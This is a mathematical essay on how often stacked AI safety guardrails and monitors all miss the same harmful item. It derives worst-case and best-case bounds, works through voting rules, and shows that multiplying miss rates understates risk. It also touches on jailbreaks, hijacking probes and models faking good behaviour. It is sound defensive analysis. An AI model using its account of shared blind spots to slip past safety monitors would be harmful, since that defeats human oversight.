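# Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds on the joint failure of stacked AI safety guardrails

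## Why separate miss rates do not fix how often the whole stack fails

A guardrail is software that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block any that look harmful. It may be a trained classifier, a keyword filter, a set of hand-written rules or a second language model acting as a judge. Developers often stack several guardrails, expecting that if one misses something harmful, another will probably catch it. How much protection the stack gives depends on how often all the guardrails miss the same item. Even accurate measurements of each guardrail's miss rate only narrow that frequency to a range, which probability theorists call the Fréchet-Hoeffding interval after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding.

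### A deployed stack and its vocabulary

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes three checks that a request to the company's image generator can go through. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it finds a violation. If the request gets through, a monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and images going into the generator and can stop the generation. The same monitor then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Any one of these checks can block the picture, so an unsafe picture reaches the user only if every check misses it.

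The arithmetic of joint misses applies most directly to stacks like OpenAI's, in which any layer can block. Anthropic describes a different arrangement for auto mode, a setting in which its Claude model carries out most actions without asking a person for approval. One layer is a classifier that evaluates each action before it executes. The other is a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool outputs for attempts to hijack the model. The probe only adds a warning to what the model reads, so the value of a correct detection depends on how Claude responds.

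A guardrail, or layer, misses when it lets a harmful item through and raises a false alarm when it blocks a harmless one. Its miss rate, written p₁ for layer 1 and p₂ for layer 2, is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested guardrails on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, counting misses among the 560 labelled "block" and false alarms among the 379 labelled "allow". In a stack, harm gets through only if every layer misses, but any one layer can block a harmless item. If the other layers keep working as before, adding a layer can therefore never let more harm through, and it can never reduce false alarms.

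Measuring a miss rate also requires deciding what counts as a miss. One of the language-model judges that Yang tested answered "review", meaning a person should check, on 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Those answers count as catches if a reviewer is on duty, but as misses if the actions go ahead before anyone checks them.

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful items that every layer in the stack lets through. OpenAI publishes a similar measure. On prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, 1.09% of attempts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other ended with an unsafe picture shown to the user. These are percentages of all prompts, including those that produced a safe picture (77.0% for the first version). Counting only the attempts that ended in a block or an unsafe picture raises the first version's rate from 1.09% to about 4.7%. OpenAI gives no separate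 miss rates for the three checks, whereas someone who assembles a stack from purchased parts usually has a miss rate for each part but none for the whole stack.

### Two tables with the same margins

Suppose that two layers judge the same 100 harmful items and that each misses 10 of them. In one possible outcome, all ten misses coincide:

| Misses coincide | Layer 2 misses | Layer 2 blocks | Total |
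|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 misses | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Layer 1 blocks | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In another, none do:

| Misses are separate | Layer 2 misses | Layer 2 blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 misses | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Layer 1 blocks | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The tables have the same totals along the right and bottom edges. Statisticians call these totals marginals because they are in the table's margins, and for a stack they are the layers' individual miss rates. The joint miss rate, in the top left cell, differs as much as these marginals allow: it is 10% when the misses coincide and zero when they are separate. In the first case, the operator could switch off layer 2 and the same ten items would get through, while in the second, each layer catches everything the other misses.

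Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one item in 100. This is the usual argument for stacking. Yang illustrates it with a rule-based layer that misses 13.4% and a judge that misses 10.5%, for which multiplication gives a joint miss rate of about 1.4%. The calculation assumes that the layers err independently, but the separate miss rates can't show whether they do. The top left cell of the table can hold any whole number from 0 to 10, and subtraction then fills the other three cells, so eleven different tables fit the same totals. Only one of those tables has the single joint miss that independence predicts.

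Separate false alarm rates do not fix the combined rate either. If two layers each block 10 of 100 harmless items, together they may block anywhere from 10 to 20, depending on how many items both block.

### Why the inside of the table is often blank

The obvious remedy is to count the joint misses, and several ordinary features of how developers build and test guardrails get in the way.

Vendors test their products on their own items. A deployer who buys a filter from one company and a judge from another receives two percentages, but the two products may not have judged any of the same items. Yang observes that the number usually reported for such a gate is its accuracy when measured alone. The two percentages may not even be usable as the margins of one table, since one vendor's items may be much harder than the other's.

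Joint misses are also rare when each layer works well. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful items and their misses are independent, both will miss the same item about once in 10,000. A test with 1,000 harmful items would most likely show no joint misses, even if the true joint rate were five times as high. Field data are limited for a related reason. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that real-world datasets for robots rarely contain catastrophic safety failures, which leaves the most critical kinds of failure underrepresented in training.

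Operating logs often can't fill the gap because they usually stop at the first block. When OpenAI's upstream check refuses a request, the request never reaches the image generator, so the monitor never checks it. The operator can then study the monitor only on requests that the upstream check let through, which may be harder or easier for the monitor than the rest. Items that every layer missed are even harder to study, because they leave no block in the log and look like ordinary traffic until somebody discovers the harm by other means.

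A co-run test avoids this problem because every layer judges every item, with no early stopping, so the tester can fill in the whole table. An end-to-end test such as OpenAI's also counts joint misses, but only for the stack as it stood during the test. OpenAI limits its findings to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the model and safeguard configurations it evaluated. If an engineer later swaps one layer for another with the same miss rate, the joint miss rate can still rise or fall.

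### Coupling and partial identification

A coupling is one way the layers' errors can occur together while each layer keeps its own miss rate. The two tables above are two couplings of the same marginals. The problem of finding which joint distributions fit a given pair of marginals is called the Fréchet problem. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) describes it using the standard terms for the two extremes, the comonotone and countermonotone couplings. Suppose each layer ranks the harmful items by difficulty and misses the hardest tenth. If both layers have the same ranking, they miss the same items, and the coupling is comonotone. If one layer's ranking is the reverse of the other's, they have no misses in common, and the coupling is countermonotone.

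Uncertainty about the coupling differs from sampling error because testing each layer separately on more items does not reduce it. When a layer misses 10 of 100 test items, its true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 5% to 18%. With a million items and the same observed rate, the margin falls below a tenth of a percentage point. But if two layers each miss 100,000 of those million items, the number that both miss could still be anything from 0 to 100,000. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that even perfect knowledge of the measured quantities determines the target only up to a range. Only information about how the misses coincide can narrow that range.

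Medicine faces a harder version of this problem. Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, consider a randomised trial in which 10% of patients recover whether treated or untreated. On average the treatment does nothing, but it could have had no effect on anybody, or cured some patients and killed as many others. The share who would die if treated but recover if untreated could be anywhere from zero to 10%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because no patient can be in both arms. Guardrail testers are better off because they can, in principle, show the same item to two layers.

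### Origin of the inequalities

The mathematics is much older than its application to AI. In *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), the English logician George Boole sought a general method for finding the probability of any event from the probabilities of any system of other events. As Mueller and Pearl recount, this work produced a pair of limits on how often two things occur together, which Boole called the major and the minor limit. He credited the minor limit to his friend Augustus De Morgan, who argued that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both.

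Mathematicians still work on the wider problem. In the most studied version, according to *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021), they know the probability of each event and of each pair of events, and look for the tightest bounds on the probability that at least one event occurs.

Fréchet published his version in 1935, 81 years after Boole, and proved that the limits are the narrowest possible when only the marginals are available. Mathematicians now call this property sharpness. Hoeffding's name comes from work on how strongly two numerical variables with given distributions can be correlated. Whitt (1976), in *Bivariate Distributions with Given Marginals*, credits Hoeffding (1940) and Fréchet (1951) with introducing the extreme cases. The version for events is enough for guardrails that only block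 or pass, but the numerical version becomes relevant when layers produce risk scores.

Later work extended the limits to more complicated rules. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, traces the limits from Boole and Fréchet to Theodore Hailperin, who used linear programming to bound any logical combination of finitely many events. This extension covers a stack that blocks an input only when two of its three layers flag it. In AI evaluation, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a procedure for deciding whether to authorise an AI system that includes bounds for dependence, credited to Fréchet. Srivastava acknowledges that the procedure has not yet been validated empirically.

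### Defence in depth and shared failures

Stacking guardrails applies defence in depth, an old principle of safety engineering that uses redundant protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. In the common Swiss cheese model, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the argument with numbers. They compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm requires all ten to fail. If the ten failures are independent, the risk is one in ten billion, far lower than with the single technique. If they are perfectly correlated, the risk is 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique, even though the individual failure rates are the same in both cases.

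Dung and Mai then ask which of these cases better describes alignment techniques, the training and design methods developers use to try to make a model safe. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a model learning early on to fake good behaviour, or a sudden jump in capabilities. The techniques' weaknesses overlap considerably. Three techniques that take few resources to apply (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) can all fail under the same five conditions. Dangerous generalisation from training to new situations threatens six of the seven techniques. However, debate between AI systems and direct editing of a model's internal representations have mostly different weaknesses, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

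This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak as a guide to runtime guardrails. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and exclude monitoring from it. Their shared failure conditions are also circumstances in which two techniques may both fail, and do not establish that the techniques fail on the same items, or how often.

OpenAI's input check and output check run on the same safety reasoning model, so a gap in that model's training could cause both checks to fail at once. But the output check examines the finished picture, which the input check could not, so it may catch what the wording of the request concealed. Kim and colleagues make a similar case for using varied safeguards in robots. A filter that prevents collisions cannot detect when the context makes handing someone a knife dangerous, and a language model that can assess the context is too slow to prevent a collision. These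 are reasons to expect misses to coincide more in one stack than in another, but they do not determine the number in the top left cell.

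## Deriving the worst-case and best-case bounds

When each of two layers misses 10% of harmful items, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Similar limits exist for any number of layers and any miss rates. They follow from two facts: a part is never larger than the whole, and several groups together never contain more items than the sum of their sizes.

In this example, three stacked layers miss harmful items with probabilities p₁ = 0.10, p₂ = 0.12 and p₃ = 0.20. The figures are invented, but the first two are close to those in Yang's illustration. Any one layer can block an item.

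### Proof of the two bounds

Write J for the joint miss rate of a stack with k layers whose miss rates are p₁, p₂, …, pₖ. The bounds are:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

The upper bound follows from set inclusion. Any item that gets past every layer must get past layer 1, so the share of items that all the layers miss, J, can't exceed p₁. The same holds for every other layer, so J can't exceed the smallest miss rate. In the example, layer 1 lets through 10 of every 100 harmful items. Only those ten can get through the whole stack, whatever layers 2 and 3 do, so J is at most 0.10.

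Only the layer with the lowest miss rate affects this bound. The worst case stays at 0.10 if an engineer reduces layer 3's miss rate from 0.20 to 0.11 or adds a fourth layer with a miss rate of 0.15. Reducing layer 1's miss rate from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the worst case to 0.05.

The lower bound is easier to derive by counting catches than misses. Layer 1 catches a share 1 − p₁ of the harmful items, layer 2 catches 1 − p₂, and the shares for all k layers add up to k − (p₁ + … + pₖ). This sum counts each item once for every layer that catches it, so the share caught by at least one layer can't exceed it, a result known as Boole's inequality or the union bound. The remaining items get through every layer, so J is at least 1 − k + (p₁ + … + pₖ). J also can't be negative, so the lower bound in the formula is the larger of that expression and zero.

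In the example, the layers catch 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80 of the harmful items. These shares add up to 2.58, which is more than 1, so the union bound allows the stack to catch every item. The formula gives 0.42 − 2 = −1.58, so the lower bound is zero. The Fréchet-Hoeffding interval for this stack is therefore [0, 0.10], and the product baseline of 0.0024 is close to the bottom.

Both proofs hold regardless of how the layers work, what training data they share or how similar their designs are. They do require all the miss rates to describe the same population of harmful items, but different vendors may report rates for different populations.

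### Couplings that attain the bounds

Showing that these bounds are sharp requires a coupling for each end of the interval that makes J equal to the bound.

A line from 0 to 1 can represent the harmful items, with each item taking up a length equal to its share of the population. If a layer's verdict can change from run to run, as a language model's can, each point represents an item together with one run. Choosing a coupling means marking, for each layer, the parts of the line it misses, whose total length must equal its miss rate.

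To construct the worst case, we start every layer's misses at 0. Layer 1 misses the stretch from 0 to 0.10, layer 2 from 0 to 0.12, and layer 3 from 0 to 0.20. These stretches are nested, so all three layers miss the part from 0 to 0.10. For any miss rates, the overlap runs from 0 to the smallest rate, so this coupling always attains the upper bound.

In the best case, the layers' catches overlap as little as possible. To arrange this, we join the ends of the line to make a circle of circumference 1. We place layer 1's catches from 0 and start each later layer's catches where the previous layer's end, going round again if necessary. Each layer's catches have length at most 1, so they never overlap themselves. If the lengths for all the layers add up to less than 1, no two layers' catches overlap, and the uncovered part has length 1 − k + (p₁ + … + pₖ). If they add up to 1 or more, the catches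 cover the whole circle and J is zero. In both cases J equals the lower bound.

In the example, layer 1 catches everything from 0 to 0.90. Layer 2's catches begin at 0.90, fill the gap that layer 1 left, and continue round to 0.78. Layer 3's catches run from 0.78 past the starting point to 0.58. The misses then occupy three separate stretches, and no item gets past more than one layer. On 100 harmful items, the two couplings look like this:

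| Layers that miss the item | Worst-case coupling | Best-case coupling |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 0 |
| Layers 2 and 3 only | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 1 only | 0 | 10 |
| Layer 2 only | 0 | 12 |
| Layer 3 only | 8 | 20 |
| None | 80 | 58 |

In both columns, layer 1 misses 10 items, layer 2 misses 12 and layer 3 misses 20.

Every joint miss rate between the bounds is also consistent with the layers' individual miss rates. For example, using the worst-case coupling for a random 40% of the items and the best-case coupling for the other 60% gives J = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04. Each layer has the same miss rate in both groups, so its overall miss rate doesn't change. Other proportions give every other value from 0 to 0.10.

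### When the lower bound is above zero

The lower bound is positive only if the miss rates add up to more than k − 1, or equivalently, only if their mean exceeds 1 − 1/k. This threshold is one half for two layers, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten. Layers that miss 10% or 20% are well below these thresholds, so the best-case joint failure rate is zero for most stacks that anyone would want to deploy.

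Suppose instead that two layers miss 60% and 70% of some class of harmful items, perhaps because an attacker has found a disguise that works against both. The layers then catch 40% and 30%. Even if they never catch the same item, they catch only 70% between them, so at least 30% gets through. The joint miss rate therefore lies in [0.3, 0.6]. On the circle, layer 1's catches run from 0 to 0.4 and layer 2's from 0.4 to 0.7, which leaves 0.7 to 1 uncovered.

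Here separate tests are enough to show that the stack performs badly, but they can never show that a stack performs better than its best layer, because the worst-case coupling is always possible. Adding a third layer that catches only 30% of the items would reduce the lower bound to zero, since that 30% might be exactly the items that the other two layers both miss.

The same inequality applies to a chain of AI agents that completes its task only if every agent succeeds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states it with success rates in place of miss rates. The lower bound is then the chain's guaranteed reliability, which is often too low to be useful. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time have a guaranteed joint success rate of zero, as do 20 agents that each succeed 95% of the time.

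Guardrail operators are in a better position than operators of agent chains because the bound that matters for safety is the upper one. They want a guarantee that the joint failure probability J is small, and the upper bound provides one whenever at least one layer catches a reasonable share of harmful items. The operator of an agent chain wants a guarantee that joint success is high, and so has to rely on the lower bound, which is often zero.

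### Layers that return scores

Many guardrails return a risk score instead of a verdict, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the layer blocks. F₁(t₁) is the share of harmful items that score t₁ or less on layer 1, which is that layer's miss rate when its threshold is t₁. The joint miss rate is then a function of all the thresholds, H(t₁, …, tₖ).

A result called Sklar's theorem separates the thresholds from the way the scores go together. Schneider (2018), in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum of Dependent Normally Distributed Random Variables*, gives the version for two variables:

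H(t₁, t₂) = C(F₁(t₁), F₂(t₂))

The function C is called a copula. It describes how the layers rank the harmful items relative to each other, without regard to the scale on which each layer scores them. If the operator moves a threshold, the miss rate that goes into C changes, but C itself stays the same. For k layers with miss rates u₁, …, uₖ, the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds in copula form are:

max(0, u₁ + … + uₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ C(u₁, …, uₖ) ≤ min(u₁, …, uₖ)

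At any fixed setting of the thresholds, the bounds are the ones already proved. If the operator relaxes layer 1's threshold in the example so that its miss rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the worst case rises only to 0.12, because layer 2 now has the lowest miss rate. *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (Tabri, 2026) proves, in a more general setting, that the bounds at fixed thresholds depend only on how many items fall on each side, so a missed item that scored just below the threshold counts the same as one that scored far below it.

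With thresholds, unlike with simple verdicts, attaining a bound could require a different coupling at each setting. The comonotone coupling attains the worst-case bound at every setting. Because all the layers rank the harmful items in the same order, their misses are nested wherever the operator puts the thresholds, and J always equals the smallest miss rate. With two layers, the countermonotone coupling, in which one ranking reverses the other, attains the best-case bound at every setting.

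With three layers, no single coupling attains the lower bound at every setting. Such a coupling would have to attain it when layers 1 and 2 each miss half the harmful items and layer 3's threshold is so high that it never blocks. The lower bound is then 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 − 2 = 0, so layers 1 and 2 must miss different halves. If layer 3 is switched back on and also set to miss half, the same calculation shows that layers 1 and 3 must miss different halves when layer 2 is off, and that layers 2 and 3 must do so when layer 1 is off. But three halves of one population can't all be separate. Joint failure can be zero at any one of these settings, but the same coupling can't achieve this at all three. With more than three layers, switching off the extra ones leads to the same contradiction.

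According to *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks* (2013), the general reason is that perfect negative dependence has no meaning for more than two variables. If layers 2 and 3 both reverse layer 1's ranking, their rankings agree with each other. Ludger Rüschendorf proved that the lower bound can still be attained at each setting separately, according to *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017).

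Mathematicians define "sharp" differently. *Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance* (2016) uses the word only for a bound that is itself a copula, so the lower bound for three or more layers is only "pointwise best-possible". Tabri calls a bound sharp if some coupling attains it at the thresholds in question. The distinction doesn't matter for an operator with fixed thresholds.

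An operator who is still choosing thresholds for three layers might plot the worst-case and best-case joint miss rates against those thresholds. A single stack could have every worst-case value on the plot, but the best-case values come from different couplings, so no single stack could have them all. Choosing thresholds by comparing best cases could therefore mean comparing results that the same three layers could never produce together.

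### False alarms

Let the three layers in the example have false-alarm rates a₁ = 0.02, a₂ = 0.03 and a₃ = 0.01. The stack's false-alarm rate, A, is the share of harmless items that at least one layer blocks.

The arguments for misses now change places. The items that the stack blocks include all those that layer 2 blocks, so A is at least 0.03. In general it is at least the largest single rate. By the union bound, A is at most the sum of the rates, and as a share it can't exceed 1:

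max(a₁, …, aₖ) ≤ A ≤ min(1, a₁ + … + aₖ)

For the example this gives [0.03, 0.06], or 300 to 600 blocked items in every 10,000 harmless ones. The stack reaches the lower end when layers 1 and 3 block only harmless items that layer 2 also blocks. It reaches the upper end when no two layers block the same harmless item, as when layer 1 blocks the stretch from 0 to 0.02, layer 2 from 0.02 to 0.05, and layer 3 from 0.05 to 0.06. If the rates added up to more than 1, laying them end to end around the circle would cover it completely, and the stack would block every harmless item.

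The interval for false alarms is much narrower in relative terms than the one for misses. Its worst case is at most k times its best case, because a sum of k rates is at most k times the largest of them. The joint miss rate has no such limit, because its best case is usually zero.

The worst cases for misses and false alarms may seem to exclude each other. Misses are most frequent when the layers' errors are nested and least frequent when the errors overlap as little as possible, while false alarms follow the opposite pattern. On this reasoning, a stack of similar layers would let more harm through but inconvenience fewer innocent users.

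The reasoning fails because the two rates apply to different populations. The coupling for the harmful items doesn't restrict the coupling for the harmless items, so the errors can be nested in one population and disjoint in the other. In the example, J and A can take any pair of values within their intervals, such as J = 0.10 and A = 0.06.

Such a stack is easy to imagine. Three classifiers trained mainly on English might all miss the same harmful requests in Zulu. On harmless English requests, one might block questions about medicines, another crime fiction, and the third discussions of computer security. To rule out this combination, an analyst would have to assume some link between the layers' behaviour on harmful items and their behaviour on harmless ones, and the marginals don't justify that assumption.

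### Stacks that vote

An operator who wants fewer false alarms may require at least two of the three layers to flag an item before the stack blocks it. A harmful item then gets through if at least two layers miss it.

The worst-case bound comes from counting misses. On 100 harmful items, the layers in the example make 10 + 12 + 20 = 42 misses. An item gets through the voting stack only if at least two layers miss it, so at most 21 items can get through. The stack's miss rate can therefore be as high as 0.21, which is worse than the 0.20 miss rate of its weakest layer alone.

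A coupling attains this figure if every miss counts, with exactly two layers missing each item that gets through:

| Layers that miss the item | Harmful items out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 only | 1 |
| Layers 1 and 3 only | 9 |
| Layers 2 and 3 only | 11 |
| None | 79 |

Layer 1 misses 1 + 9 = 10 items, layer 2 misses 1 + 11 = 12, and layer 3 misses 9 + 11 = 20, as required. Each of the 21 items that get through receives one correct flag, but the rule requires two to block it. If one flag were enough, the same three layers with the same coupling would let nothing through.

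A voting stack can have a higher miss rate under other couplings than under the nested one. If the misses were nested, at least two layers would miss the stretch from 0 to 0.12, so the stack's miss rate would be 0.12. An engineer who treated the greatest overlap between the layers' blind spots as the worst case would underestimate the true worst case by almost half. Nesting places third misses on items that two layers already miss, where they don't raise the stack's miss rate.

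The counting argument works for any voting rule. If a stack of k layers blocks an item only when at least q of them flag it, a harmful item gets through when at least r = k − q + 1 layers miss it. The share of harmful items that get through is at most (p₁ + … + pₖ)/r, a bound known as Rüger's inequality. For majority voting with an odd number of layers, the bound is 2k/(k + 1) times the mean miss rate. This factor is 1.5 for three layers and about 1.67 for five, and it never reaches 2.

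When the miss rates are very unequal, the worst case can be lower than half their total. Suppose layer 3 missed 50% of items instead of 20%. Half the total would be 0.72/2 = 0.36. But any item that two layers miss must get past layer 1 or layer 2, and those layers together miss at most 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 of items. The worst case is therefore 0.22, even if layer 3 misses everything.

In general, if at least r of the k layers miss an item, then after leaving out any s of them, at least r − s of the others still miss it. Leaving out the s layers with the highest miss rates gives the tightest limit for that s. The refined bound is the smallest result over all the choices of s:

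share of items that at least r layers miss ≤ the smallest value, for s = 0, 1, …, r − 1, of (sum of the k − s lowest miss rates)/(r − s), or 1 if that is smaller

Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, attribute this formula to Rüger (1978) and describe it as the tightest possible when the events can depend on each other in any way. For the running example, s = 0 gives 0.42/2 = 0.21 and s = 1 gives 0.22/1 = 0.22, so the bound is 0.21. Setting r = k gives the smallest miss rate, which is the upper bound for a stack where any layer can block. Setting r = 1 gives the union bound.

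The circle also gives a coupling that attains the refined bound. Suppose the bound, B, is below 1 and the calculation that produced it left out s layers. Since leaving out one more or one fewer layer would not have given a smaller result, some algebra shows that every omitted layer has a miss rate of at least B and every remaining layer has a miss rate of at most B. In the coupling, each omitted layer misses all of a stretch of the line with length B, and any misses it has left over go elsewhere. The misses of the remaining layers add up to (r − s) × B. If the ends of the stretch are joined into a circle and these misses are laid end to end around it, they cover every point exactly r − s times. Exactly r layers, including the s omitted ones, therefore miss each item in the stretch.

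In the running example, no layer is left out and the circle has a circumference of 0.21. Layer 1's misses run from 0 to 0.10. Layer 2's run from 0.10 to 0.21, then wrap around to cover 0 to 0.01. Layer 3's run from 0.01 to 0.21. The overlaps give the 1, 9 and 11 items in the table. If no choice of s gives a result below 1, the misses add up to at least r. Laid around a circle of circumference 1, they cover every point at least r times, so everything gets through.

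The best case for a voting stack comes from applying the same formula to catches. With two flags needed from three layers, the stack stops an item if at least two layers catch it. The catch rates of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80 are high enough for this to happen on every harmful item, so the lower bound is zero. False alarms follow the same pattern, since the stack now blocks a harmless item only if at least two layers flag it. The complete set of intervals for the example is:

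| Flags needed to block | Harmful items let through | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Two | 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Three | 0.20 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.01 |

Requiring a second flag roughly doubles the worst case for misses and halves the worst case for false alarms. With these rates, the voting stack's worst case for false alarms is no higher than the original stack's best case, though this would not hold if all three layers had the same false-alarm rate. Requiring all three flags guarantees that at least 20% of harmful items get through, because every item that layer 3 misses gets through.

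*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tested a voting scheme whose layers are copies of a language model. A generator drafts a response, several checkers vote on it, and if too few approve, the generator drafts another. The checkers sample their answers separately, so their votes on any given response are independent. Their misses can still coincide across responses, because some bad responses are harder to recognise. If checkers approve 20% of bad responses on average, each bad response might have a one-in-five chance of approval from each checker. It is also possible that every checker always approves the same fifth of bad responses, and then adding checkers would not catch any more of them.

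Watts and Sokol compared two ways of predicting what share of approved responses would be bad. One assumed the same approval rate for all bad responses, while the other used a separate rate for each response in a sample. In a test where a chatbot had to keep a password secret, the prediction was 2.2% with the uniform rate and 4.2% with separate rates. The observed figure was 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3% to 4.5%, so the uniform rate made the scheme look somewhat safer than it was. In a mathematics task, the predictions were 15.5% and 17.2%, against an observed 15.6%, and the differences between responses hardly mattered.

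## What multiplying the miss rates assumes

Multiplying the three miss rates in the running example gives the product baseline of 0.0024. This is the joint miss rate if the layers' misses are independent, which is one of the many couplings the marginals allow. The worst-case bound of 0.10 is about 42 times as high.

### Independence as one coupling among many

Suppose the stack receives 10,000 harmful items. Layer 1 misses 1,000 of them. Layer 2 misses 12% of harmful items overall, and under independence it also misses 12% of these 1,000, so 120 get past both layers. Layer 3 then misses 20% of the 120, so 24 get past all three.

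The second and third steps apply a rate measured on all harmful items to items that another layer has already missed. Separate tests of each layer don't measure how it performs on those items.

The gap between the product baseline and the worst case grows with the number of layers. Dividing the smallest miss rate by the product of all the miss rates leaves 1 divided by the product of the others. Adding a layer that misses 20% to the example therefore makes the ratio five times larger. With layers that each miss 10%, the figures are:

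| Layers | Product baseline | Worst-case bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.1 | 1,000,000,000 |

The last row matches the ten alignment techniques in Dung and Mai's illustration. With ten layers, a very small departure from independence can make the estimate far too low. If one harmful item in a million defeats every layer, the joint miss rate is at least one in a million, which is 10,000 times the product baseline. Testing the layers separately would not reveal this, because one item in a million is too few to notice in a miss rate of 10%.

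### The identity for two layers

For two layers, a single number describes how far the coupling is from independence. Let M₁ equal 1 when layer 1 misses an item and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way. The mean of M₁ is p₁, and its variance is p₁(1 − p₁). The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its mean is the joint miss rate J. The covariance of the two indicators is therefore J − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation φ, and rearranging gives:

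J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this identity to stacked defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* Multiplying the miss rates is the special case where φ is zero. They stress that the identity holds only if both layers judge the same input. If an attacker finds one prompt that beats a filter and a different prompt that beats a classifier, both asking for the same forbidden thing, there may still be no single prompt that beats both.

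When miss rates are low, even a small correlation can make the second term of the identity larger than the first. Two layers that each miss 1% have a product baseline of 0.0001. A correlation of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, adds 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00099. The joint miss rate is then about 0.0011, eleven times the baseline.

A second layer can still be well worth having when φ is positive. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it helps whenever it blocks anything the first layer lets through. If two layers each miss 10% and φ is 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. The second layer then stops 63% of what gets past the first, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

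With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate. Suppose every pair in the running example is independent, so that layers 1 and 2 both miss 1.2% of items, layers 1 and 3 both miss 2%, and layers 2 and 3 both miss 2.4%. Layer 3 might still miss every item that layers 1 and 2 both miss, or none of them. The joint miss rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 1.2%, and the top of that range is five times the product baseline. Finding no correlation between any two layers is not enough to justify multiplying the three rates.

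### Which way the error goes

If φ is positive, the joint miss rate is higher than the product of the individual miss rates, so multiplying them makes the stack look safer than it is. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that multiplication instead makes a chain in which every part must succeed look less reliable than it is.

Suppose two parts each fail 10% of the time and always fail together. If they are redundant, so that harm requires both to fail, multiplying their failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 1%, but the true rate is 10%. If they form a chain, multiplying their success rates gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, but the true success rate is 90%. Both estimates are off by nine percentage points. The chain's error is cautious and fairly small in proportion, but the redundant pair's error makes failure look ten times rarer than it is.

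Positive dependence also affects votes. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a system of three AI agents that each succeed 61% of the time, where at least two must succeed for the system to succeed. If the agents failed independently, the system would fail 33.8% of the time. With the correlation they measured between agents running the same model, one compatible coupling gives a failure rate near 37%. They present this as an illustration, since other couplings with the same pairwise correlations would give different rates.

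A harmless item gets through a guardrail stack only if every layer passes it. In the running example, the layers pass 98%, 97% and 99% of harmless items. Multiplying these rates gives 94.1%, so the product baseline for false alarms is 5.9%, close to the top of the 3% to 6% interval. If the layers tend to block the same harmless items, the true rate is lower. Assuming independence therefore gives this stack a miss rate near its best case but a false alarm rate near its worst.

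### How shared difficulty creates dependence

Layers can miss the same harmful items simply because some are harder to recognise than others, even if the layers share no code or training data.

Suppose that 90% of harmful items are easy and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 91% of those. On any given item, the two layers err independently, as if each tossed its own weighted coin. The totals are:

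| Items | Share of all items | One given layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.81% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.29% |

Each layer misses 10% of items overall, so the product baseline is 1%, but 8.3% of items get past both layers. This is because 91% of the items that get past layer 1 are hard ones. Layer 2 therefore receives a much harder mixture than it did in its own test, and it misses 83% of that mixture. Adding more layers of the same kind helps little. With three, 7.5% of items would get past every layer, against a baseline of 0.1%, and with ten, 3.9% still would.

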